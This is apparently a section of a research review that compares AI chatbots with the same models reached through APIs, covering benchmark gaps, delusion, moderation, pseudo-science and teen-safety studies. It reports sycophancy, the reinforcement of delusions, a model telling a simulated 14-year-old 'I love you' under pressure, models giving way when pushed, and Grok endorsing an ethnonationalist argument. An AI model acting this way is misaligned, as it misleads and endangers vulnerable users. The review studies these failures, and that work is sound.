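The API's average lead of 3.4 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide because there are only nine benchmarks and the gap varies greatly between them. When Wang and colleagues kept the nine benchmarks fixed and resampled only the questions, they got an estimate of 3.2 points and a much narrower interval, from 2.8 to 3.6.

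| Benchmark | Task | API's lead in points (95% interval) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.8) | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 0.9 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Questions from 57 academic subjects | 1.6 (0.5 to 2.7) | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 3.5 (2.3 to 4.8) | 0.96 |
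| WinoGrande | Filling a blank with one of two candidates | 5.3 (4.0 to 6.7) | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.1) | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual questions | 3.9 (2.5 to 5.4) | 0.96 |
| AITA | Judging who is at fault in a personal dispute | 11.9 (9.6 to 14.2) | 0.50 |

All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the chatbot, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Of the 63 combinations of seven systems and nine benchmarks, 42 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The API score was higher in 40 of those, and the chatbot score was higher in two, both for GPT 5.3 Instant.

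The count of 42 is less reliable for new questions than for the ones in the study. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.4 points lower on BBQ in the chatbot, or about seven questions in 200. It got nearly every question consistently right or wrong, so the repeated runs add little information about how it would do on other questions about stereotypes. But the paper's test for each cell treats the runs as largely independent evidence, which gives a standard error of 0.45 points. Treating each question as a single observation gives a standard error of at least 1.3 points. The gap for Opus would still be significant, but Claude Sonnet's gap of 1.5 points on the same benchmark, about three questions, would not.

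Test-retest agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chatbots. Most of this difference came from ChatGPT, where agreement was 5.6 points lower in the chatbot for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 points lower for GPT 5.3 Instant. For the other five systems, the difference averaged about one point.

### A reversed ranking on the bias test

The mean rank correlation across the nine benchmarks was 0.52, so a ranking made through the API was only a moderate guide to the ranking in the chatbots. The BBQ results show how this can happen. Each BBQ question follows a short story about two people or groups. The model can choose either one or answer that there is not enough information. A model that relies on stereotypes will pick one of the two when the story gives no grounds for doing so.

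| System | API score | API rank | Chatbot score | Chatbot rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 1 | 93.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 2 | 93.1% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | 3 | 91.3% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 4 | 91.0% | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 5 | 90.8% | 6 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 6 | 93.9% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 7 | 84.0% | 7 |

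GPT 5.4 Thinking scores higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone who used the API scores to choose the less biased of the two for a school's ChatGPT accounts would pick the wrong one. The two rankings of the seven systems differ only because GPT 5.3 Instant is five places higher in the chatbot, which moves five other systems down one place each. Claude Haiku is last in both. The squared rank changes add up to 25 + 5 = 30, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 180/336 = 0.46.

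The reversal also depends on small differences. GPT 5.4 Thinking's lead of 1.3 points through the API amounts to fewer than three questions in 200, and its deficit of 3.1 points in the chatbot to about six. To check whether accounts were treated differently, Wang and colleagues ran BBQ from three ChatGPT accounts, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9%, 93.8% and 90.7%. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but the lowest score is slightly below GPT 5.4 Thinking's 90.8%, so another choice of accounts might have removed the reversal.

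In that account check, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on BBQ from all three accounts, but the main results give its chatbot score as 93.1%, with no explanation for the difference. If the lower figure is right, Sonnet's API and chatbot scores differ by more than ten points instead of 1.5, and its chatbot rank is close to last.

Rank correlations are likely to be low when systems' scores are close together. On GSM8K, where the correlation was only 0.07, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, a difference of about three questions out of 237. On AA-Omniscience, API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and the ranking hardly changed between the API and the chatbot. Wang and colleagues do not report how closely the rankings from separate sets of API runs agree. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 comes from switching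 between the API and the chatbot, and how much comes from random variation in the scores of closely matched systems.

### Attempts to reproduce the chatbot through the API

If researchers could make the API behave like the chatbot, they could keep the API's speed and low cost. For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues first tried placing circulating copies of the companies' system prompts, the chatbots' hidden instructions, before each question. Agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' 94.8%, so the instructions may account for much of the chatbots' inconsistency.

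The prompts did not, however, bring the API's accuracy appreciably closer to the chatbot's. The paper gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, as 6.5 points before the prompts were added and 6.4 after. The results in its own table average 3.8 and 4.2, which also shows no narrowing. The difference remained significant in 22 of 45 cells.

With the added prompt, the API's average lead over the chatbot shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5, but largely because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the plain API and 91.3% in the chatbot, but only 63.0% through the API with the prompt. On AITA, Claude Opus scored 79.2% through the plain API and 68.1% in the chatbot, and the prompt raised the API score to 88.0%, further from the chatbot's. Hidden instructions may still explain part of the API's average lead, since the lead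 falls to 1.1 points even without the extreme HellaSwag result. But a researcher who adds a circulating prompt can't assume that it will move the score on any one benchmark closer to the chatbot's.

One likely reason is that the prompts were not the ones in use. Even Anthropic publishes only one version of its instructions for current models. Some chats with web search turned off use that version, and other chats use unpublished versions.

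Wang and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time for four models. Changing the temperature or top-*p* never altered accuracy significantly, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points. Claude Haiku's results suggest why no single setting would reproduce the chatbot's scores. Turning on reasoning lowered its HellaSwag score from about 92% to about 88%, near the chatbot's 89.2%, but raised its BBQ score from about 88% to about 92%, further from the chatbot's 84.0%.

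These experiments covered only HellaSwag and BBQ, with three runs per setting, so settings could still explain the much larger gaps on other benchmarks. The largest gap on an ability test was on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. Less reasoning time in ChatGPT cannot fully explain this gap, because GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off scored 85.4% through the API, still ten points above the chatbot. ChatGPT's answers on this benchmark also varied more between runs, with 77.5% agreement compared with 95.9% through the API.

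Researchers may not be able to vary the sampling for GPT 5.3 Instant at all. A user reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *API model* that the corresponding API model accepts neither a temperature nor a top-*p* setting.

### How much of the gap is solid

AITA, the benchmark with by far the largest gap, measures sycophancy rather than ability. It takes its name and its disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of its 100 pairs contains a post whose author the forum judged to be in the right and a rewrite in which the author is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku failed 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the chatbot. GPT 5.3 Instant failed slightly fewer in the chatbot (29%) than through the API (32%).

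Averaging the AITA result with tests of mathematics and science makes the general loss of accuracy look larger than it was. The mean gap across all nine benchmarks is about 3.5 points, but it falls to 2.4 without AITA. On the other eight benchmarks, all seven systems still score higher on average through the API, by 1.3 to 4.5 points, and 36 of the 56 comparisons between a system's API and chatbot scores are significant by the paper's test.

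Wang and colleagues also conclude that switching from the API to the chatbot can reduce accuracy as much as going back a full model version. The comparison is weak because their newer version, GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off, scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks. The 4.5-point difference between versions is an average of changes regardless of direction, and most were declines, so it does not measure how much accuracy a user would lose by going back a version.

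A more basic objection is that the API and the chatbot may have served different checkpoints, in which case the study compared two models rather than two ways of reaching the same model. OpenAI provides evidence against this for GPT 5.3 Instant, stating that the API model "points to the GPT-5.3 Instant snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". If that was accurate during the tests, some other layer must have produced that system's 2.4-point gap. The statement does not cover GPT 5.4 Thinking, which had the largest overall gap. For that system, the researchers used an API version fixed on 5 March 2026, while ChatGPT's version could have changed at any time before the tests ended on 24 May.

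The match was also approximate for Gemini. The researchers paired the app's Fast and Thinking modes with low and high reasoning settings on one API model. Those two settings scored almost the same through the API, 90.4% and 90.6%, but in the app Fast mode scored 86.1% and Thinking mode 88.7%. The modes may therefore differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

Whether the chatbot differs from the API because of a system prompt or a different model checkpoint, a published API score does not accurately describe the chatbot. An outside researcher who knows the system prompt could correct for it by adding it to the API request, but has no way to correct for an unknown checkpoint.

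The questions were also unlike ordinary conversation. Each ARC prompt contained 25 solved examples before the real question, and the multiple-choice prompts ended with the word "Answer:". The researchers switched off memory and search to make the chatbots as similar to the API as they could. Many customers use the chatbots with both on, and search might well raise scores on factual questions. The study therefore doesn't show that people get worse answers from chatbots than developers get from APIs.

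Other kinds of questions have produced different patterns. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the API and the app that reversed for Gemini. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which used longer conversations, found gaps in opposite directions for two ChatGPT models.

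Wang and colleagues tested only one subscription plan per company, and only on the websites. Results may also differ in phone apps. *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces* reports that ChatGPT-4o's open-ended answers received higher quality ratings on the website than in the phone app, while Qwen2.5-Max, a Chinese model, did better in the app.

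The study shows that the same questions can produce measurably different scores through the API and in the chatbot, and that the settings available to outsiders do not reliably remove the difference. Outside the sycophancy test, the scores were within five points of each other in 51 of 56 comparisons, so an API test is usually good enough to tell a system that answers 90% of science questions correctly from one that answers 60%. It cannot show which of two chatbots is better when their scores differ by two or three points, as they often do at the top of a leaderboard. For sycophancy, researchers would have to test the chatbot itself, because the API and chatbot scores differed by more than seven points for six of the seven systems.

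## Safety behaviour through the API and in the chatbot

Studies comparing a chatbot with the same model behind an API sometimes found the chatbot safer and sometimes the API, even though companies add filters and hidden instructions to their chatbots largely to prevent harm. The result could change with the model, the month of the test, or who or what judged the responses.

### Long conversations about delusions

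*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026 by Peter Kirgis, Ben Hawriluk and colleagues, examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking over a long conversation. News stories the previous summer had described people who became delusional, and a few who killed themselves, after long conversations with chatbots.

Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, played the user. It was instructed to act as a trusting "seeker" who latches onto ideas, and to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not start it. Each conversation opened with one of 14 messages from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. Five suggested the onset of mania or psychosis. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed elevators were stopping at the floor they had in mind. Another five were about conspiracies, and the other four were open-ended, including one about whether the chatbot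 is conscious.

The researchers used each opening message four times, once with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) in ChatGPT and once with each through the API. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 replies. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and the website. For the API, the researchers chose the two model names that OpenAI provides for access to ChatGPT's own models.

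Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, emotional escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and referring the user to outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3 and could mark the same behaviour several times in one reply. The score for behaviour *b* in conversation *c* is the total strength divided by the number of turns, *T*:

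*s̄<sub>b,c</sub>* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *s<sub>b,t,c</sub>*

A reply with one strong piece of flattery and two mild ones therefore adds 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 to the sycophancy total for its conversation. The table gives averages over the 14 conversations and the two human graders, with standard errors in brackets.

| Score per turn | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
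| All negative behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
| All positive behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Referral to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

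GPT-4o's negative score was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, and its score for referring users to help was 40 times as high in ChatGPT as through the API. The 40 is imprecise because the API score is a rounded number close to zero, but the difference is large. Over 280 turns, the referrals add up to about 227 strength points in ChatGPT and 6 through the API.

GPT-5 showed the reverse, with slightly more negative behaviour and less positive behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API. The negative scores differ by 0.31 (standard error about 0.8) and the positive scores by 1.83 (standard error about 1.0), so neither difference is statistically significant, assuming the two sets of conversations are independent. The study therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 was less safe in ChatGPT than through the API. It does show that the gap between the API and ChatGPT differed between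 the two models, by 5.6 points for negative behaviour (standard error about 2.1).

Anyone who uses the API to judge whether a new model is safer than the old one can greatly overestimate the improvement in the chatbot. Through the API, negative behaviour fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and positive behaviour rose seventeenfold. In ChatGPT, negative behaviour fell by 69%, and the rise in positive behaviour, from 2.39 to 3.22, was within the margin of error. The API results did correctly identify the better model.

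In Kirgis's study, sycophancy barely differed between the API and ChatGPT for either model, although it showed the largest gap in the study by Wang and colleagues. Kirgis's graders marked overt praise, not whether the model sided with the user in a dispute.

The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. From the first turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in ChatGPT, but its scores in ChatGPT caught up, and there was little difference after turn 15. A test of one or two turns would have made ChatGPT look much safer than it was in longer conversations. GPT-4o's referrals to help in ChatGPT peaked at turn 4 and then declined, whereas GPT-5's increased until near the end.

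One possible cause is ChatGPT's router. OpenAI had announced that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happens through the API. Some of the ChatGPT replies they recorded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from a more cautious model. The results by topic are consistent with this explanation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's positive score was higher than its negative score in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. The researchers could not test the explanation because they could not see which model answered.

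### Limits of the delusion study

The test used only 14 opening messages, all from one benchmark. The simulated user may not resemble real people in distress, and real conversations can run far beyond 20 turns. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which excluded memory of earlier conversations, although they suspect that such memory makes delusions worse.

The graders often disagreed. The correlation between the two research assistants' scores was 0.41 across the eight separate behaviours and 0.52 for the combined positive and negative scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the scores for that behaviour mean little. It was 0.68 for referrals to help, which are easier to recognise and which also showed the widest gap for GPT-4o. Each human grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. Averaging over 280 turns removes much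 of the random disagreement, and the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

The API requests also went through OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter in their study of pseudo-science, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those obtained through the companies' own APIs. Part of the gap that Kirgis and colleagues measured could therefore come from the reseller. The reseller is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o almost never referred users to help, but it could easily account for a difference as small as GPT-5's.

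The API results also changed over time. SpiralBench's creator, Sam Paech, published results for the same opening messages in mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5 launched. In those results, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name in early October, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar factor. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two tests.

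Only GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and its results were more dramatic than those of the human graders, whose October scores put positive behaviour ahead by a factor of 2.6. The cause of the reversal is unknown. OpenAI describes this API name as a pointer to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the company may have replaced the model. In that case, the August results described a model that was no longer available under that name in October.

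### Moderation of sensitive statements

A filter should most clearly affect questions that a company would prefer its chatbot not to answer. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, crime and other sensitive subjects. They ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a head of state. The researchers sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, through both the API and the website, during one week in October 2025. They entered the statements on the websites by hand because the sites blocked their automation software.

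Judges then decided which of the two answers to each statement was more moderated, meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge assigned to each side. In the remaining pairs, the judge found no difference or, in a few cases, the human judges could not decide.

| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated |
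|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites consistently apply more restrictive moderation. The difference is in that direction in every row, but it is clear only in Claude's judgements. Splits of 6 to 4 and 3 to 1 could easily arise by chance, and so could GPT-4o's 18 to 13. Even GPT-4o's 18 to 9 split for Gemini is not significant at the usual threshold. GPT-4o's figures are the share of pairs in which one answer was more moderated than the other, although the abstract describes them as the share of responses that were moderated.

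Claude's figures depend on what counts as moderation. The judges' instructions included warnings and disclaimers as well as refusals. ChatGPT's answers on the website averaged 2,752 characters, about twice the length of those through the API, which left more room for caveats. Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The model judges' prompt may also have revealed where each answer came from. It attached a label to each answer, and the published answer categories suggest that the labels were "API" and "WebUI". The two human annotators were authors of the paper and reached their verdicts together, so those verdicts are not independent evidence either.

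The researchers also used a classifier, a smaller model trained to label a single answer as moderated or unmoderated without seeing the other one. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the website figure was lower than the API figure, at 78% and 89%. The paper's combined figures of 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs hide this reversal. The direction of the difference also depended on the topic. GPT-4o judged Gemini's website answers to be the more moderated seven times as often as its API answers on sexuality, but it more often judged the API answers to be the more moderated on crime, drugs and violence. With 20 statements per topic, these ratios come from a handful of answers.

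### Scores for a pseudo-scientific claim

Scarso and colleagues avoided having to judge free text by asking the models to rate a paragraph's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The paragraph begins with accepted ideas about evolution and ends by presenting migration as a threat to the genetic continuity of populations. Its argument follows the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter, whose views mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. As a check, the researchers also asked the models to rate a standard account of natural selection and a long-refuted theory of inheritance. Through both the API and the chatbot, the models gave the first an average score of 95 to 100 and the second 0 to 5.

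The answers to Salter's argument varied much more. The table shows the average scores in February 2026 for the eight models that the researchers tested both through the API and in the chatbot.

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
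| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Grok 4.1 Fast, the default model in the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, endorsed the argument strongly through the API and almost not at all on the website. Thirteen of the 15 website runs returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42, for an average of 5.5. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because Grok's slower reasoning modes gave moderate scores with explanations. However, Grok still rated the natural selection paragraph highly on the website, so it was not returning zero for everything. A zero is also closer to the scientific consensus than the API score of 75. Whatever produced the zeros, someone who tested only the API would have reported that Grok validates the argument, while most people who asked on the website would have seen it reject the argument outright.

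The opposite was true three months earlier, in early November 2025, when Grok 4 gave the argument an average score of 71.0 on Grok's website and 24.8 through the API. About two weeks before that, the website's average had been 33.2, with individual scores from 10 to 92. xAI published no explanation for the change.

The models also differed in where they refused. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to score the argument in all 15 website runs, on the grounds that a number would lend it scientific credibility, but scored it 25 in every API run. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs and never on the website.

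The study used one argument and asked for only a number in reply, which few users would do. It also set the API's temperature to zero, while the websites used whatever settings the companies had chosen. This helps explain why website scores varied more from run to run, though random variation alone would not produce a 70-point gap.

### A replica of Amazon's shopping assistant

Some products have no API, so researchers who want to test them at scale have to build a copy. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tried this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They wanted to know whether Rufus served people less well when they wrote in dialects such as African American, Indian or Singaporean English.

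The researchers first entered 720 questions by hand in Amazon's app. Rufus gave more wrong answers in each of those three dialects than in standard American English. Its most distinctive failure involved questions that leave out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. In 25 of 36 cases, Rufus responded to questions like "This jacket machine washable?" by searching for other products instead of answering. When the verb was included, it answered only 6 of 108 questions incorrectly.

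Harvey and colleagues built a replica of Amazon's Rufus chatbot by giving GPT-4o-mini, through the API, a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's. They could not confirm that the prompt was genuine, and they knew that Rufus ran on a different model. Still, the replica and the real Rufus matched on more than 90% of the shared questions in whether they expressed uncertainty, for example by asking the customer to clarify. The replica also did worse in the minority dialects.

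This is the most encouraging result for researchers who depend on an API, but it covers only part of the product's behaviour. The replica had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not test the correctness of its answers, the area where Rufus failed most clearly. Agreement on a yes-or-no measure can also be high by chance when one answer is rare. Two unrelated systems that each expressed uncertainty 5% of the time would agree on about 90% of questions.

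Harvey and colleagues advise researchers to use a copy of a product only if they know the underlying model and the system prompt, and to leave out any behaviour that depends on parts they cannot reproduce. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, for example, sends sums to a calculator, so researchers cannot test its arithmetic on a copy that lacks one. They also recommend asking the real product a small sample of the same questions to check that the copy behaves similarly.

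### Why a correction does not work

If the difference between chatbot and API were constant, researchers could measure it once on a few systems and adjust every later API result. With *A* for the result through the API, *P* for the result in the product and δ for the difference, the correction would be

*P* = *A* + δ

In the February scores for Salter's argument, δ averages about −7.8 points. Adding that average to all eight API scores brings the two Grok 4.1 models closer to their website scores but moves the other six further away. A separate correction for each model would also go out of date, as it would have for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose δ changed from −3.1 in late November to −69.5 in mid-February.

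The same problem appears in conversations about delusions, where δ for negative behaviour was −5.3 for GPT-4o and +0.3 for GPT-5. Cantor and colleagues asked chatbots suicide-related questions and found a gap between the API and the chatbot that reversed for Gemini. The direction of the gap was more consistent on Wang and colleagues' general benchmarks, where the API usually scored higher.

Chatbots are not always more restrained than APIs. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the chatbot. The models' answers were more hostile through the chatbots, although the researchers had expected the chatbots' safety restrictions to have the opposite effect. The chatbot answers came from 15 volunteers' own accounts, in Russian, and the instructions differed slightly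 from those for the API, so personalisation or wording may explain the difference.

The layers of a product can push its behaviour in different directions, which would explain the lack of a consistent pattern. A filter or router may make answers more cautious, while a system prompt that tells the model to match the user's tone may make it more agreeable. The net effect depends on how each model responds to the combination, and the company can change any layer.

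### A large study of teenagers' safety

Many large safety studies still rely on the API because nothing else is practical at their scale. For *SAFE-Teen* (November 2026), Mock, Chen and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges each between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Typing that many messages could take more than four years at the pace of the five people who entered questions into ChatGPT Health.

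Twelve clinicians helped design the test. They wrote or reviewed 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. The versions of a scenario differ in whether the teenager accepts help, how much the teenager reveals, and whether the teenager pushes back when the chatbot sets a limit. One language model played the teenager and another judged the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt stating that the user was a teenager and asking for extra care.

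Without the prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria, and with it they failed 24.9%. These rates are high partly because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it for the whole scenario. With the prompt, the failure rate for encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Under pressure from a simulated 14-year-old, GPT-5.6 Luna said "I love you" after telling the teenager several times that it could not honestly say it. When teenagers pushed back in the tests without the prompt, failures rose by about 12 percentage points on both diagnosing mental health conditions and helping with substance misuse.

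The API is most useful for comparisons like these. The researchers could copy a conversation at the moment a chatbot set a limit, continue it with different replies from the teenager, and attribute any difference in the chatbot's responses to those replies. They would not have had that control on ChatGPT's website. Their finding is therefore strong evidence that the models give way under pressure, and a good reason to look for the same weakness in the apps.

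The failure rates are much weaker evidence about what happens to a teenager who uses ChatGPT or Gemini. Companies' real instructions for teenage users are often secret, so Mock and colleagues wrote an approximation based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. They acknowledge that it is an approximation, and for some popular providers they chose settings meant to resemble the free products. But their discussion of limitations does not address the other differences between an API and an app. For instance, their transcripts would never include a crisis notice that the app's own software displays.

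Their results also show how much an unknown prompt can matter. Without a system prompt, Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, both failed about 52% of the criteria. With the same one-paragraph prompt added, Grok failed 22% and MiniMax 40%. The prompt also changed the top-ranked model from GPT-6.1 Sol to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting. A ranking of models tested through the API is therefore a poor basis for telling parents which app is safest.

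A check on the apps themselves could be much smaller. To estimate a failure rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 290 independent conversations per app, which would take five people two weeks to type. But to see the protections that a company reserves for teenagers, they would probably need accounts registered to teenagers, which would be difficult because the companies prohibit false registration details.

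## Personalised answers and unannounced updates

Even with unlimited access to the chat interface, researchers would have no single, fixed version of ChatGPT to test. Two customers who type the same words on the same day may get different models or different hidden context, and a month later the product may have changed while keeping the same name.

### Differences between users

Researchers can switch off memory, buy the same plan for every account and work from one location, but they cannot see which experiment the company has put an account in. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they also cannot use a program to test OpenAI's router at scale.

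*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, by Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo, compares the answers real users received with those from a model that knew nothing about the user. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 questions, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. Two came from the college medicine part of MMLU, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of simple moral judgements. For comparison, the researchers sent the questions repeatedly through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

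When the question was which companies the user might like, the API answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In the users' own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. One of the researchers' measures of this spread was entropy:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is option *i*'s share of all the recommendations in 100 answers. *H* is ln 5, or 1.61, if every answer lists the same five options, and ln 500, or 6.21, if all 500 recommendations differ. The users' answers were more varied than the API's on all nine questions, by this measure and two simpler ones.

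One of the medical questions produced all four possible answers across users. The researchers chose the questions because the API's answers to them already varied, so this result doesn't show how often medical answers depend on who asks.

Because putting a whole benchmark to real users would have cost too much, the researchers simulated ten users. They placed an invented personal profile, or someone's old chatbot conversation, before each of 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without the added text. For Gemini, the simulated users scored consistently below those runs. The researchers compare the variation with the 3.7 points separating first from fifth place on a public leaderboard. However, an old conversation on an unrelated subject may lower a score by distracting the model, which is different from what happens when a product recalls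 a few relevant facts.

Personalisation is probably not the only reason the API's answers differed from those given to real accounts, because the chatbots also had their companies' hidden instructions and settings. ChatGPT users in the survey were told to make sure that memory was on and invited to fill in custom instructions, so their accounts may have been more personalised than usual. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey did not finish it, some because they were reluctant to log in. Each participant asked each question only once, so the data do not measure how much a single user's answers would have varied by chance.

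### Two accounts, one question

Suppose a researcher has two accounts. In one, the chatbot's memory says that the user has no health insurance, and in the other the memory is empty. Both accounts ask whether a swollen knee needs a doctor this week. If the chatbot ignores the memory and says yes to everyone 70% of the time, the chance that the two accounts get different answers on a single try is

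2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Two screenshots with different answers are therefore almost no evidence of personalisation. Suppose the researcher asks 20 times from each account and gets 16 yeses from one and 11 from the other. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. If the researcher asked 100 times from each account and got the same proportions (80 against 55), the standard error would fall below 7 points, and chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference.

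The researcher would then know that the two accounts get different answers, but not that insurance is the reason, the same difficulty that Gorijavolu and colleagues met with their simulated patients. The company might have put them in different experiments or routed one of them to another model. More questions from the same two accounts cannot settle this. The researcher needs several accounts of each kind, with the insurance detail assigned at random. With *k* accounts of each kind and *n* questions per account, the variance of the measured difference *D* is

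Var(*D*) = 2(σ²/*k* + *w*/(*kn*))

where σ² is the variance between accounts that look identical from outside, and *w* is the variance between repeated answers within one account. Take σ = 0.10 and *w* = 0.20. One account of each kind, asked 100 times, gives a standard error of about 15 points. Ten accounts of each kind, asked ten times each, give about 8 points for the same number of questions. But the second design needs 20 accounts, and inventing their owners may break the companies' terms.

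Hidden differences between accounts may be small for some tasks. When Wang and colleagues compared BBQ scores across accounts, the three Gemini accounts scored between 91.2% and 91.8% and the three Claude Haiku accounts between 82.8% and 84.0%. Memory was off, so these results are little evidence of how much accounts with years of stored conversations would differ.

### Changes under an unchanged name

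Some API names include a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", and refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which the company can point to a new checkpoint at any time. One such alias produced mostly harmful behaviour in the delusion tests of August 2025 and mostly protective behaviour that October. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*

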